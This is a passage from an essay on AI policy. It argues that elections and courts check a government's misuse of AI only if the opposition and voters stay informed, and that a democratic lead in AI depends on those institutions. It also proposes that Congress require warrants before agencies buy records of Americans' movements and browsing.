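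Elections are an even slower check, but a president tempted to spy on opponents has to worry about losing office. They protect people only if the opposition can organise and voters can find out what the government is doing. This is why mass surveillance and propaganda are more dangerous to a democracy than most other uses of AI.

A democratic lead is therefore probably safer than an authoritarian one, but its safety depends on courts, voters and rival companies, which a rushed or secret national project could weaken. Some ways of protecting them would barely reduce the lead. If Congress required agencies to get a warrant before buying records of Americans' movements and browsing, it would close the legal gap that Amodei complained about without delaying any new model.
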